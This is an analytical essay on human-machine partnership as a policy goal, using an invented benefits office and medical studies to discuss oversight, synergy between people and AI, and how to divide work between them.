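# Human-machine partnership as a policy goal: what it would require and why it is hard to specify

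## What human-machine partnership means and what calls for it leave out

In a human-machine partnership, people and AI systems contribute to one task under stated roles, powers and duties. Governments, professional bodies and AI companies often name it as a goal for using AI at work and in public services. The idea predates nearly all of the technology. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed a close partnership between people and computers at a time when a user with a new problem might wait days for a printout. He also specified who would do what, which many later writers who use the word "partnership" have not done.

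In his scheme, people set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. Computers do the routine work between decisions. They turn hypotheses into testable models, run the models against data, plot the graphs and work out what follows. People also handle cases so unusual that the computer has no procedure for them. Each kind of case is very unlikely, but there are many kinds, and their combined probability is often "much too large to neglect". Computers could help with diagnosis and with spotting patterns, but only in "a clearly secondary status".

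Licklider admitted that the evidence behind this split was thin. He found no time-and-motion study of technical thinking, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he kept records on himself. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, calculating, plotting, and explaining to an assistant how to plot. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, but no two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. He spent several hours making the figures comparable, then needed only a few seconds to get the answer. One man's records can't support a general claim about skilled work, and he hoped that his own case was not typical, but they do support his method of finding out how time is spent before deciding what to give to a machine.

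Licklider had already seen systems whose designers tried to automate everything, fell short, and kept people on to do the rest. Those people were there "more to help than to be helped", and he did not count such systems as symbiosis. An official whose whole job is to click "confirm" on a machine's decisions is in much the same position as those people.

He also expected the partnership to end, because machines would probably outdo people at most kinds of thinking eventually. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would not do much thinking of military significance by themselves before 1980. That left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". So a human role that rests on ability will end at some point, even if nobody knows when. A role can also rest on other reasons, such as the view that a person who loses her income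 deserves a decision from someone who must answer for it. That reason would still hold if machines became more accurate. People who call for partnership seldom say which kind of reason they have.

### The benefits office and the basic terms

An invented example helps distinguish the terms. A benefits office decides 1,000 applications a week. Its caseworkers alone get 800 right, and an AI system alone gets 900 right. For now, "right" means what a careful review of the whole file would conclude. It matters whether the caseworkers' 200 errors and the system's 100 fall on the same applications, but these totals don't show that.

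Automation is a machine doing all or part of a task that a person did before. If the office lets the system decide all 1,000 applications, it gets 900 right each week instead of 800, but there is no partnership. Augmentation is a person doing better with AI than without it, so a minister who promises to "augment" the caseworkers could keep that promise with any result above 800. Caseworkers who consult the system and get 850 right are augmented, even though the system alone would have got 50 more right. The American Medical Association uses "AI" to stand for "augmented intelligence". Synergy, which some authors call complementarity, is stricter. It requires the person with AI to do better than either would alone, which in this office means getting more than 900 right.

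Human oversight means that a person, the overseer, monitors an AI system and can correct or stop it. In an override, a person replaces the system's output with their own decision. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. For example, a caseworker at a benefits office must sign each letter before it goes out. With a human on the loop, the system sends the letters by itself while a caseworker watches and can step in.

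Not everyone uses these phrases in the same way. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of sixty years of work on human-AI collaboration, uses "human in the loop" for people whose feedback helps to improve a model, and who need not approve anything. Under this definition, a supplier could satisfy a contract that asks for "a human in the loop" without a caseworker ever seeing a decision before the applicant did.

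### Four relations under one word

"Partnership" can mean at least four relations between the caseworkers and the system. The system may be a tool that acts only when asked. For example, a caseworker asks it to find the rule on income from lodgers, reads the answer and decides. It may instead be a supervised system, which produces a decision on every application while a caseworker approves each one or monitors the decisions as they are made.

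A teammate has its own share of the work and some initiative. It takes up files unasked, requests a missing payslip, and questions a caseworker's decision that doesn't fit the evidence, and she can question its decisions in the same way. With a delegate, the office sets a goal, such as clearing the backlog, and reviews the results. The delegate would be an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself using tools and accounts. It might write to applicants, check their bank records and release payments before anyone reviewed its work.

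These relations differ in who can start an action and whether a person sees it before it takes effect. European aviation regulators grade AI systems in roughly this way, and human-AI teaming is one of their levels. An office can have all four relations at once, and a relation can shift into another without anyone deciding to change it. For example, a caseworker who approves several hundred decisions in a row without opening a file is officially a supervisor but has in practice delegated the decisions.

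### The dispute over "partner"

In *Trustworthy Human-AI Partnerships*, Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings expect people to work with AI systems "as fully autonomous partners, rather than purely tools". They acknowledge that some developers keep matters simple by leaving a person in control throughout, as when a voice assistant asks for confirmation before it buys something. But they argue that when many machines and many people work together, each with their own aims, their joint behaviour is hard to predict or control, even if each part is simple. They therefore define a trustworthy partnership as one in which people and machines can rely on each other, organise themselves to use each other's strengths, and answer for their actions.

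Kartik Talamadupula, head of AI at Wand Synthesis AI, draws a similar conclusion in *Can AI Make the Team?*, an article in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing professionals. He thinks an AI system can contribute as a real team member only if people give it more autonomy, which requires both trust and checks. His company sells an operating system for mixed workforces of people and AI, so he has a commercial interest in describing AI as a team member.

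Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who used to run the Allen Institute for AI, told the same magazine that "partner" makes people think of AI as human, "and that's a mistake". He would treat AI as a powerful tool and its output as one input to people's decisions. He said AI has had too much influence on sentencing in the courts, while doctors have discounted it too much. The courts' error looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong or to miss what it fails to flag. But neither example shows that the word "partner" caused the error, since a judge can rely too heavily on a risk score without thinking of it as a partner.

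Ben Shneiderman, a pioneer of research on how people use computers, makes the fuller case against the word. He wants AI to "amplify, rather than erode, human agency", as quoted in *Maintaining Control Over AI*, a 2021 set of responses to him in Issues in Science and Technology. Tong quotes him urging designers to describe "powerful tool-like appliances" instead of "intelligent autonomous teammates". According to Tong, responsibility stays with the user when AI is described as a tool but becomes unclear when it is described as a teammate.

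Shneiderman also argues that more automation need not mean less control. He treats the two as separate scales and asks designers to score high on both. A digital camera, for example, measures the light and steadies the image automatically, while the photographer still controls the picture. This shows that the combination is possible, but it works because the photographer sees the picture at once and can take another. A benefits office that sends out 1,000 decisions a week has no comparable view of its results unless someone builds one.

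Tong traces the disagreement to the 1960s, with Licklider favouring the machine as teammate and the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who set out a programme for "augmenting human intellect" in 1962, favouring the machine as tool. This contrast is too simple, because in Licklider's scheme people set the goals and judge the machine's work. Tong describes Licklider's partnership as "co-equal", and Licklider did want to think with a computer as one thinks with a colleague, but the roles he gave people put him much closer to Shneiderman than to the idea of the machine as an equal.

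A fair part of the dispute is only about words. Karen Panetta, a dean at Tufts University who appears in the same magazine article, considers it "essential" that people partner with AI, but she also wants people to verify its decisions and make every diagnosis. Etzioni rejects "partnership" but accepts "symbiotic relationship", though Licklider used both terms for the same thing. If Panetta and Etzioni each ran a benefits office, their caseworkers would probably work in much the same way.

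The disagreement starts to matter in practice when a system acts without being asked. "Tool" is then the wrong description, and someone has to write down what the system may start, what it must hand back and whom it must notify. Those rules define a role, even if people reject the word "teammate". Etzioni and Shneiderman are right, however, that responsibility should not come with the role, because an AI system cannot lose a job or pay damages as a human colleague can. It is therefore sensible to give roles to both people and machines but to hold only people and organisations responsible. That means dropping the part of Ramchurn and colleagues' definition that makes machines accountable too.

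The choice of word still affects what developers prioritise. Tong observes that a team that thinks it is building a tool will put human control and explanation first, while one that thinks it is building a partner may favour autonomy and fluent conversation.

### What current calls leave blank

Official calls for partnership tend to leave all of this out. The Chinese State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) is a national plan for spreading AI through the economy and public administration. One section is headed "a new landscape of human-computer symbiosis in social governance" and calls for government services with "whole-process intelligent paperwork", which would include the work of a benefits office. The section does not specify whether an official or a system makes the decision, or who may reverse it. The plan does set targets for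 the penetration rate of new smart devices and AI agents, which is to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, but an office could help meet both targets while its decisions got worse.

Advisers to the European Commission drew finer distinctions in November 2026. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They would let lower-risk uses of AI move faster and would require stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards where a deployment is high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. They would rely on existing law for enforcement, above all the EU AI Act. An office could at least use these criteria to decide when to take more care. The advisers also want Europe to safeguard "human agency", which could refer to the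 agency of several different people.

In *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a comment on the statement's abstract and the Commission's news page, the small American nonprofit DG Humana asked whether the advisers meant the agency of the operator, the overseer, or the person on whom the system acts. In its hypothetical case, a housing clerk receives a ranked list of 200 applicants each morning, with a one-line reason beside each name. She may move any name, but she has only forty minutes, or twelve seconds per name. She cannot see what the ranking left out, and the applicants have no way to reach her, so a rule that protects her power to move names may do nothing for them.

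The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 grew out of a meeting that King Charles held with leaders of the AI industry. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists human accountability among their themes. According to the Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), people should remain responsible for the most consequential decisions. A family and the treasury would disagree about whether stopping that family's housing benefit is such a decision. The principles include no mechanisms for putting them into practice, which is consistent with the Ditchley Foundation's statement that they are "not to prescribe a regulatory system". John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed them and said the remaining work includes making clear who is accountable at each stage of a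 system's life.

In the same week, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). He was talking about the most advanced models and a point at which people might have little or no part in developing AI, which would be the end of the interim Licklider described. A manager who applied his statement to an office would still have to decide whether people must approve every letter the system writes or only be able to turn the system off.

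### Seven questions for a specification

Anyone who wants a working arrangement has to fill these blanks, and they come down to seven questions.

1. What is the goal, and how will the office measure it? It might want more right decisions, faster ones, or fewer wrongful refusals, and these can pull apart. One of the 2021 responses in Issues in Science and Technology already complained that countries were adopting AI strategies quickly with little attention to measuring their success.

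2. Who does which part of the work? The answer has to cover Licklider's rare cases. Suppose there are 50 kinds of odd application and each turns up once in 1,000. The office then meets about 50 of them every week.

3. What does the overseer see, and what can she do? The housing clerk had the power to change any placement and neither the time nor the information to use it well.

4. What must the AI system do? It might have to flag files that it handles badly, keep a record of its steps, and stop when a caseworker tells it to.

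5. Who answers for harm? The candidates include the caseworker, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system in its work, here the office) and the provider (the organisation that supplies it). Ramchurn and colleagues show how quickly the trail tangles. In their disaster-relief example drones photograph the ground, people and software label the images together, other people pick the places that need food, and planning software helps to route the deliveries. If a parcel goes missing, any link in that chain may be at fault, and only a record of every step will show which.

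6. Who agreed to the arrangement, and who gains from it? If the system halves the hours that an application takes, the benefit could go to applicants as a shorter queue, to caseworkers as time or pay, to the treasury, or to the provider in fees.

7. How will the office test the arrangement, and when will it revise it? There is a precedent for settling this at the outset. When the US Congress first authorised electronic surveillance in criminal investigations, it also required detailed annual reports on how well the technique worked, and a contributor to Issues in Science and Technology noted that officials and the public still found them useful fifty years later.

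These questions have to be settled together. If a single caseworker spent twelve seconds on each decision, as the housing clerk did on each name, she could approve the benefits office's whole week of 1,000 decisions in three hours and twenty minutes. That would put a human in the loop and take little staff time. But if the goal is to get more than 900 decisions right, she has to find errors that the system missed. She can't do that in twelve seconds a decision, so choosing that limit in answer to the third question means giving up the goal set in answer to the first.

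## Choosing the goal and measuring it

A benefits office that promises better decisions has to say what they will be better than. Suppose its caseworkers alone get 800 applications right in a week, and its AI system alone gets 900 right. Augmentation means that the caseworkers and the system together get more right than the caseworkers alone, which here is more than 800. Synergy means that together they get more right than either does alone, which here is more than 900.

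*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) points out that most people who praise human-AI teams have synergy in mind, because otherwise they would use whichever of the human or the AI does better alone. Augmentation can be a sensible goal where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. But an office that wants synergy is aiming for something researchers have seldom found.

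### What the experiments found

Vaccaro and her co-authors ran a meta-analysis, pooling the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, or separate measured comparisons. The researchers used Hedges' g to put tasks as different as classifying images and writing code on one scale. It is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but did worse than whichever of people or AI was better alone by 0.23, a small effect.

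That average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both people and the AI when people alone were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = -0.54). One set of experiments in the sample, by Cabrera and colleagues, produced both results with the same design. On fake hotel reviews, people got 55 per cent right, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. On photographs of birds, people got 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore the AI.

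Most of those experiments predate the wide use of generative AI, which produces text, images and code. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and screen studies and extract the data. The new sample has 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes and hardly overlaps with the old one, yet the pattern is the same. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better of the two by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because few researchers had measured the AI alone. A supplier who cites research showing that AI "helps staff" is therefore probably citing the easier comparison, which is with people working alone.

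The gain over people alone was larger when the AI was stronger than the people, mostly in tasks that involve choosing between options. Teams that divided the work did better on both measures. Gains over people alone were also larger when the AI gave explanations, though the 2024 analysis had found no such effect. These findings suggest possible causes but don't establish them, because Vaccaro and colleagues tested the features one at a time, did not correct for the number of tests, and could not isolate the effects of features that tend to occur together.

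The headline loss is more robust, since removing eight outlying experiments shrank it only to -0.20. The gain over people alone may be somewhat inflated, because smaller experiments reported larger gains. The three researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage of the automated process, and they included only peer-reviewed work, which tends to lag behind the newest models. Both analyses put speed, accuracy and creative quality on one scale, so neither can be used to predict how many decisions a given office would get right.

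The 2024 analysis suggests that the invented office should expect trouble when people and the AI decide benefit claims together. Deciding claims means choosing between options, and the office's AI is better at this than its staff. Under those conditions, teams in the analysis fell furthest short of the AI alone. Drafting letters to applicants might go better, since in tasks where people create something, the analysis found that teams had a small gain over the better of the human or the AI alone, though the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

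### When a caseworker can beat the system

Whether synergy is possible depends on how often the caseworkers and the system get the same applications wrong. If their errors are independent, the system is right on 90 per cent of the 800 applications the caseworkers get right and 90 per cent of the 200 they get wrong. The second column below shows the result, and the third shows an office with the same totals where the caseworkers and the system tend to get the same applications wrong.

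| Out of 1,000 applications | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 780 |
| Only the AI system right | 180 | 120 |
| Only the caseworker right | 80 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 80 |

Suppose that the caseworker forms her own view, sees the system's answer and then decides. Assume too that when the two agree, she leaves the answer alone. Two numbers then describe her. With probability *a* she yields to the system when it is right and she is wrong. With probability *b* she holds to her own answer when she is right and the system is wrong. With independent errors, the team gets this many right:

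T = 720 + 180*a* + 80*b*

If she yields to nine in ten correct answers (*a* = 0.9), she beats the system's 900 as long as *b* is above 0.225, so she can miss three-quarters of the errors she could have caught and still beat it. If *a* is 0.7, *b* must be above 0.675. Refusing correct advice lowers her score a lot because she has 180 chances to do it and only 80 chances to correct one of the system's errors.

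With overlapping errors, the formula becomes T = 780 + 120*a* + 20*b*. When *a* is 0.9, *b* must now exceed 0.6. When *a* is 0.7, no value of *b* is enough, because even a caseworker who never gave up a right answer would reach only 884.

The formula also explains why experiments so often find augmentation without synergy. A caseworker who can't tell the system's good answers from its bad ones might yield to it in 60 per cent of disagreements, whether it is right or wrong. Then *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.4, and the team gets 860 right. If she yields more often, the total rises towards 900, but it can't exceed 900 unless she has some idea when the system is wrong.

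Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove the general rule. If the AI is more accurate than the person, and any answer they agree on becomes final, synergy occurs exactly when the person's overrides are right more often than wrong.

They also counted what doctors did in seven diagnostic studies, and those counts give real values for *a* and *b*. In each study the doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last column below applies the doctors' rates to the invented office with independent errors.

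| Diagnostic task | *a* | *b* | Synergy in the study | Office total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 0.16 | 0.91 | No | 822 |
| Heart traces | 0.41 | 0.86 | No | 862 |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 0.37 | 0.85 | No | 854 |
| Lesions of the small bowel | 0.34 | 0.85 | No | 850 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 0.34 | 0.78 | Yes | 843 |
| Lesions of the colon and rectum | 0.77 | 0.64 | Yes | 909 |
| Spinal X-rays | 0.81 | 0.90 | Yes | 938 |

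Only two of the seven pairs of rates would take the office past 900. If the errors overlapped, none would, and the best would reach 895. The colitis doctors achieved synergy with a low *a* because, unlike the caseworkers, they were more accurate than the AI to begin with.

Campagner and colleagues describe the four failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it, but their counts suggest that the doctors failed because they rejected correct advice. In those four studies, the doctors kept at least 85 per cent of their own right answers when the AI was wrong. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they rejected its answer in 59 to 84 per cent of cases. Committing to a diagnosis first may have made them stubborn, and five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, which the doctors may have had little reason to trust. Caseworkers who see the system's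 answer first may well make the opposite mistake and accept wrong answers, through automation bias.

The assumption about shared answers also holds only approximately. The doctors reading spinal X-rays changed 16 diagnoses that they and the AI had both got right, and corrected 10 that both had got wrong.

People may be able to learn better rates. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that the typical experiment gave people 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether they had been right. Only ten papers included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. Synergy tended to be positive (0.30) when people had both explanations from the AI and this feedback, and negative (-0.31) when they had explanations without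 feedback. No experiment in the set varied the feedback itself, so something else about those studies could account for the difference. But the mechanism is plausible, and this feedback is often missing in benefits work, where a caseworker may never hear whether a refusal was right unless the applicant appeals. The office would have to produce the feedback by reviewing a sample of files.

### Counting the overlap

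An office can use an audit to find out which column of the first table it is in. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes one for hospitals that is easy to adapt. Staff record their own decision before they see the system's. The auditors run a fixed version of the system on the same information, score both answers against an agreed standard, and sort every case into the four cells. Two systems can both be 90 per cent accurate while one fails where the staff fail and the other is right where they are wrong, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to which one to buy. The auditors then repeat the test with staff using the system, because the first round shows only how many errors each side could catch, not how many it does catch.

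In one worked example, an audit of 1,000 hospital cases shows that clinicians are wrong in 9.5 per cent and the model in 7.5 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71 per cent of cases. Both are actually wrong in 1.5 per cent, about twice as many, so the hospital can't count on one to catch the other's mistakes.

Showing that errors are close to independent takes far more cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest a limit of 1.2 times the number of shared errors that independence would predict. With the error rates in their example, a pair whose errors were independent would pass that test in only 3 per cent of audits of 1,000 cases and 60 per cent of audits of 20,000. For the benefits office, 20,000 files is twenty weeks of work, though its higher error rates would reduce the number needed. Each file also needs a careful review to establish the right answer, and reviewers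 will sometimes disagree. For example, there may be no single right answer to whether an applicant who spends three nights a week with a former partner "lives with" them. The measure is therefore least reliable on contested cases, where people most want human judgement.

### Pooling answers instead of supervising

One line of research does regularly find synergy, using designs with no supervisor. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, took 2,133 written medical cases and 40,762 diagnoses that doctors had entered on an online platform. They gave the same cases to five large language models and afterwards combined the answers by a fixed scoring rule. A diagnosis earned more points if it ranked higher on its source's list and if that source had been more accurate on other cases. Four of the five models outperformed the average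 doctor, but adding one doctor's answer to any model's still improved the result.

This worked because doctors and models made different errors. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and individual doctors named it in 30 to 38 per cent of those cases. When a doctor and a model were both wrong, they rarely chose the same wrong diagnosis, so the right diagnosis tended to get more support than any single wrong one.

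The doctors in this study never saw a model's answer, so they couldn't defer to it, take offence at it or reject it. The same scoring rule settled every disagreement. A supervisor sees the answer, reacts to it and has the last word, so the result depends on her *a* and *b*. The pooled study therefore shows that doctors have information the models lack, but it gives no reason to think that a doctor with a veto would use that information well.

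Pooling also suits open questions better than yes-or-no ones. A diagnosis has thousands of possible answers but a claim often has only two, so a caseworker and a system that are both wrong about a claim will give the same wrong answer. With one caseworker and one system, a rule that gives more weight to the more accurate party always follows the system and gets 900 files right. To improve on that, the office would need another source of information, such as a second caseworker who decides the disputed files without seeing either answer. With independent errors, there are 260 disputed files, she gets 80 per cent of them right, and the total rises to 928. With overlapping errors, there are 140 disputed files, and the same accuracy gives a total of 892, which is worse than the system alone.

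The gains in the diagnosis study are probably near the upper limit of what a clinic could expect, as Zöller and colleagues acknowledge, because editors chose the cases partly for their teaching value and may have left out the easy ones. The study used models from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the best of them gained least from a doctor's help, so the benefit may well be smaller with the far stronger models of late 2026.

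### The dispute in medicine

Medicine has already had to consider what follows if people no longer make AI's results more accurate. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI, at five mental tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They think a doctor assigned to correct the AI's errors will probably make its results worse.

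*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, while 20 doctors did so in 15.9 per cent of a subset of 302. In a randomised trial, patients with diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care. The article also cites the 2024 meta-analysis, experts' tendency to overrule algorithms they know to be more accurate, and signs that doctors lose skill when they rely on AI.

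Some of the comparisons are biased in the AI's favor. In one test, on 56 difficult cases, the doctors had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The paper acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases, and that a few recent studies found doctors as good as AI or better. But most of the studies it reviewed did not cover reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the evidence may also understate what AI can do.

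Two authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI* discloses Vinod Khosla's investment in a start-up, co-founded by his son, in which doctors supervise AI assistants, so these financial interests do not all favor the same position.

Their argument is strongest as a claim about direction, that synergy becomes harder to achieve as the AI improves. Suppose the benefits system improves from 900 right to 950 while the caseworkers stay at 800, with independent errors. For a caseworker with an *a* of 0.9, the *b* needed for synergy rises from 0.225 to 0.475. At 980, no value of *b* is enough. But oversight does not always make results worse. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's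 input, and the meta-analysis concluded that people should look for better ways to combine the two, not stop combining them. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that, in studies comparing clinicians alone, AI alone and the two together, clinicians with AI did not always beat AI alone, but it described the evidence as highly uncertain.

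The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents American doctors and so has an interest in the question, had adopted policies in June 2026 that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), its chief executive, John Whyte, answered the essay by asking whether "simply performing a diagnostic test" is the practice of medicine, and he didn't think it was. The same week, the AMA published *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework that accepts that tasks will move to machines and says the aim is not to preserve all of them. It bases the doctor's role on lasting responsibilities such as keeping patients' trust, weighing risks against a patient's own goals, and being accountable for the decision.

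Much of this is compatible with the essay. An AI system could make the diagnosis while a doctor explains it, helps the patient choose and takes responsibility for the care. The association and the essay differ on who should decide when the doctor and the system disagree about the diagnosis. The association would let the doctor decide, but it doesn't say how many extra wrong diagnoses it would accept as a result. The essay would sometimes let the system decide, and it leaves liability and payment as urgent problems for others to solve.

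### What the accuracy figure leaves out

A benefits office faces the same choice, and it can't decide just by counting correct decisions, because some errors do more harm than others. Suppose that 70 of the system's 100 errors are wrongful refusals and 30 are wrongful awards, while the caseworkers' 200 errors are 40 refusals and 160 awards. The system is better if all errors count equally. If a wrongful refusal counts as five times as bad as a wrongful award, the system's errors add up to 380 and the caseworkers' to 360, so the caseworkers are better. The ranking flips when the ratio passes about 4.3. The office can calculate that point, but it can't determine by audit whether leaving a family without rent money is four times or ten times as bad as an overpayment. Vaccaro and colleagues recommended measures that weight errors by their consequences in 2024, noting that people may be worth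 including if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even where the AI is more accurate on average.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, give further reasons not to treat synergy as the whole goal. It is a relative measure, so a poor caseworker and a poor system can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. A gain in the total can hide a loss for one group, such as applicants whose documents are in another language. The measure also leaves out the resources used to achieve the gain. If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.5, the office gets 922 right, 22 more than the system alone. At 15 minutes a file, the caseworkers spend 250 hours to get them, or more than 11 hours for each extra right decision. That could be a good use of public money if the errors avoided are wrongful refusals, but a poor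 one if they are small errors in the amount paid.

Other goals call for different arrangements. Suppose the caseworkers have an *a* of 0.7 and a *b* of 0.5, so that with the system they get 886 cases right a week, 14 fewer than the system alone. If the office cares only about accuracy, it should let the system decide alone. If it believes that nobody should lose an income without a decision from a person who must answer for it, it can keep the caseworkers in charge and accept the 14 extra errors. That is a defensible choice about legitimacy, but the office should disclose the extra errors and not present the arrangement as a way to improve accuracy.

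If the goal is to protect jobs, caseworkers don't need to check files at all. The 250 hours amount to about seven full-time posts, and the same people could visit applicants who can't manage the form or chase missing documents for them. Preserving skill requires caseworkers to keep deciding some files without help, which is nearly the opposite of what protecting accuracy requires. The AMA similarly wants future doctors to keep independent expertise, because they can't oversee a system doing work they no longer know how to do.

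These goals compete for the same files. Suppose the office asks for at least 900 right decisions a week but also reserves 100 ordinary files for caseworkers to decide unaided, and lets their decisions stand. The caseworkers would get about 80 right, so the other 900 files would have to yield 820 right decisions. The system alone would get 810. The office would then need synergy on those 900 files to match what the system could have done alone on all 1,000. If its caseworkers can't provide it, the office has to lower the target or cut the practice.

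## Dividing the work between people and AI systems

Once the benefits office has chosen a goal, it has to decide whether a person or an AI system does each part of an application. Engineers call this function allocation and developed most of its methods for aircraft, air traffic control and remotely operated vehicles. The choice affects accuracy as well as working lives, since teams that divided the work did better in the 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues.

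### From lists to levels

The oldest method of dividing work between people and machines is to list what each does better. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, published in 1951 by a committee led by the American psychologist Paul Fitts, compared people with "present-day machines". It rated people better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of information for a long time, reasoning from examples to general rules, and exercising judgement. It rated machines better at reacting fast, applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once. A designer could use the list to break a job into parts and assign each part to whichever was better at it.

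Machines have since overtaken people in several of the abilities that Fitts's list credited to humans. Any office computer stores more than a caseworker can remember, and the system in the hypothetical office judges claims more accurately than she does. If the office had written the list into its procedures, it would now be reserving work for people because of things they no longer do better than machines.

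A list also assigns each task only to the person or to the machine. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at MIT, described a ten-level scale from one to the other in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). Signals travel slowly under water, so an undersea robot has to do some things without waiting for instructions. At level 1 the person gets no help with the decision. Over the next three levels the computer offers options, narrows them down and then suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, which is a human in the loop. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action, which is one form of a human on the loop. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts first and tells the person afterwards, respectively always, on request, or only if its program selects the event for reporting. At level 10 the person has no part.

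A single level of automation can't describe a system that reads every bank statement itself but leaves every decision to a caseworker. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore set a separate level for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting on the decision. The benefits office might automate the gathering and analysis heavily, leave the decision to the caseworker, and let the system send the letter and the payment once she has decided.

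They also proposed choosing the levels in two steps. The designer first considers how a level would affect the person's workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and skills, and then how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong outcome would do. The designer can then automate much of the gathering and analysis of information where the machine is reliable, while being more cautious about automating decisions that could do serious harm.

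### What happens to the work that remains

Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002) that lists and levels both wrongly assume a designer can hand one task to a machine and leave the rest of the job unchanged. The initials stand for "men are better at, machines are better at". In practice, automation changes the human work that remains. It creates new tasks, such as setting up the machine and working out what it is doing, and it removes information that people used to pick up as they worked.

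Suppose the benefits system takes over reading bank statements, and the caseworker now sees only a monthly income figure. When she read the statements herself, she also noticed other things, such as a regular transfer from someone who might live with the applicant. Nobody listed noticing transfers as a task, so nobody assigned it to the system. Her next task, deciding who belongs to the household, is now harder, although it looks the same on the office's chart.

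Dekker and Woods think designers should ask how people and machines can get along together. That is a good question, but the office still has to decide who reads the statements. Their objection is most useful as a reason to test a division of labour on real files and see what changes before making it permanent.

Jason Metcalfe and colleagues made a related objection in *Systemic Oversimplification Limits the Potential for Human-AI Partnership* (2021). They treat ability as changing with how certain the information is, how much time is available to respond and how complex the task is. The claim that "people are better at judgement" can therefore be true in some conditions and false in others. A caseworker with an hour and a phone may judge a household better than the system does, but may do worse with two minutes and a scanned form.

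In *Coactive Design* (2014), Matthew Johnson and colleagues turned this kind of criticism into a procedure called interdependence analysis. They break a job into subtasks and list the abilities each one needs. For each subtask, they assess whether each possible performer can do all of it reliably, all of it with some errors, only part of it, or none of it. They also assess whether the other party could help, and whether that help is essential or would only make the work faster or more reliable.

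The last step is to write down what the two parties must know about each other in each workable combination. Johnson and colleagues sort these requirements into three kinds: each party must be able to observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it where necessary. For the bank statements, the analysis might show that the system can read them all with some errors and that a caseworker could make the result more reliable. She would then need to see which figures were uncertain and which page they came from, and the system would need a way to accept her correction and recalculate the claim. A plain list would assign the task to the machine and leave out these requirements.

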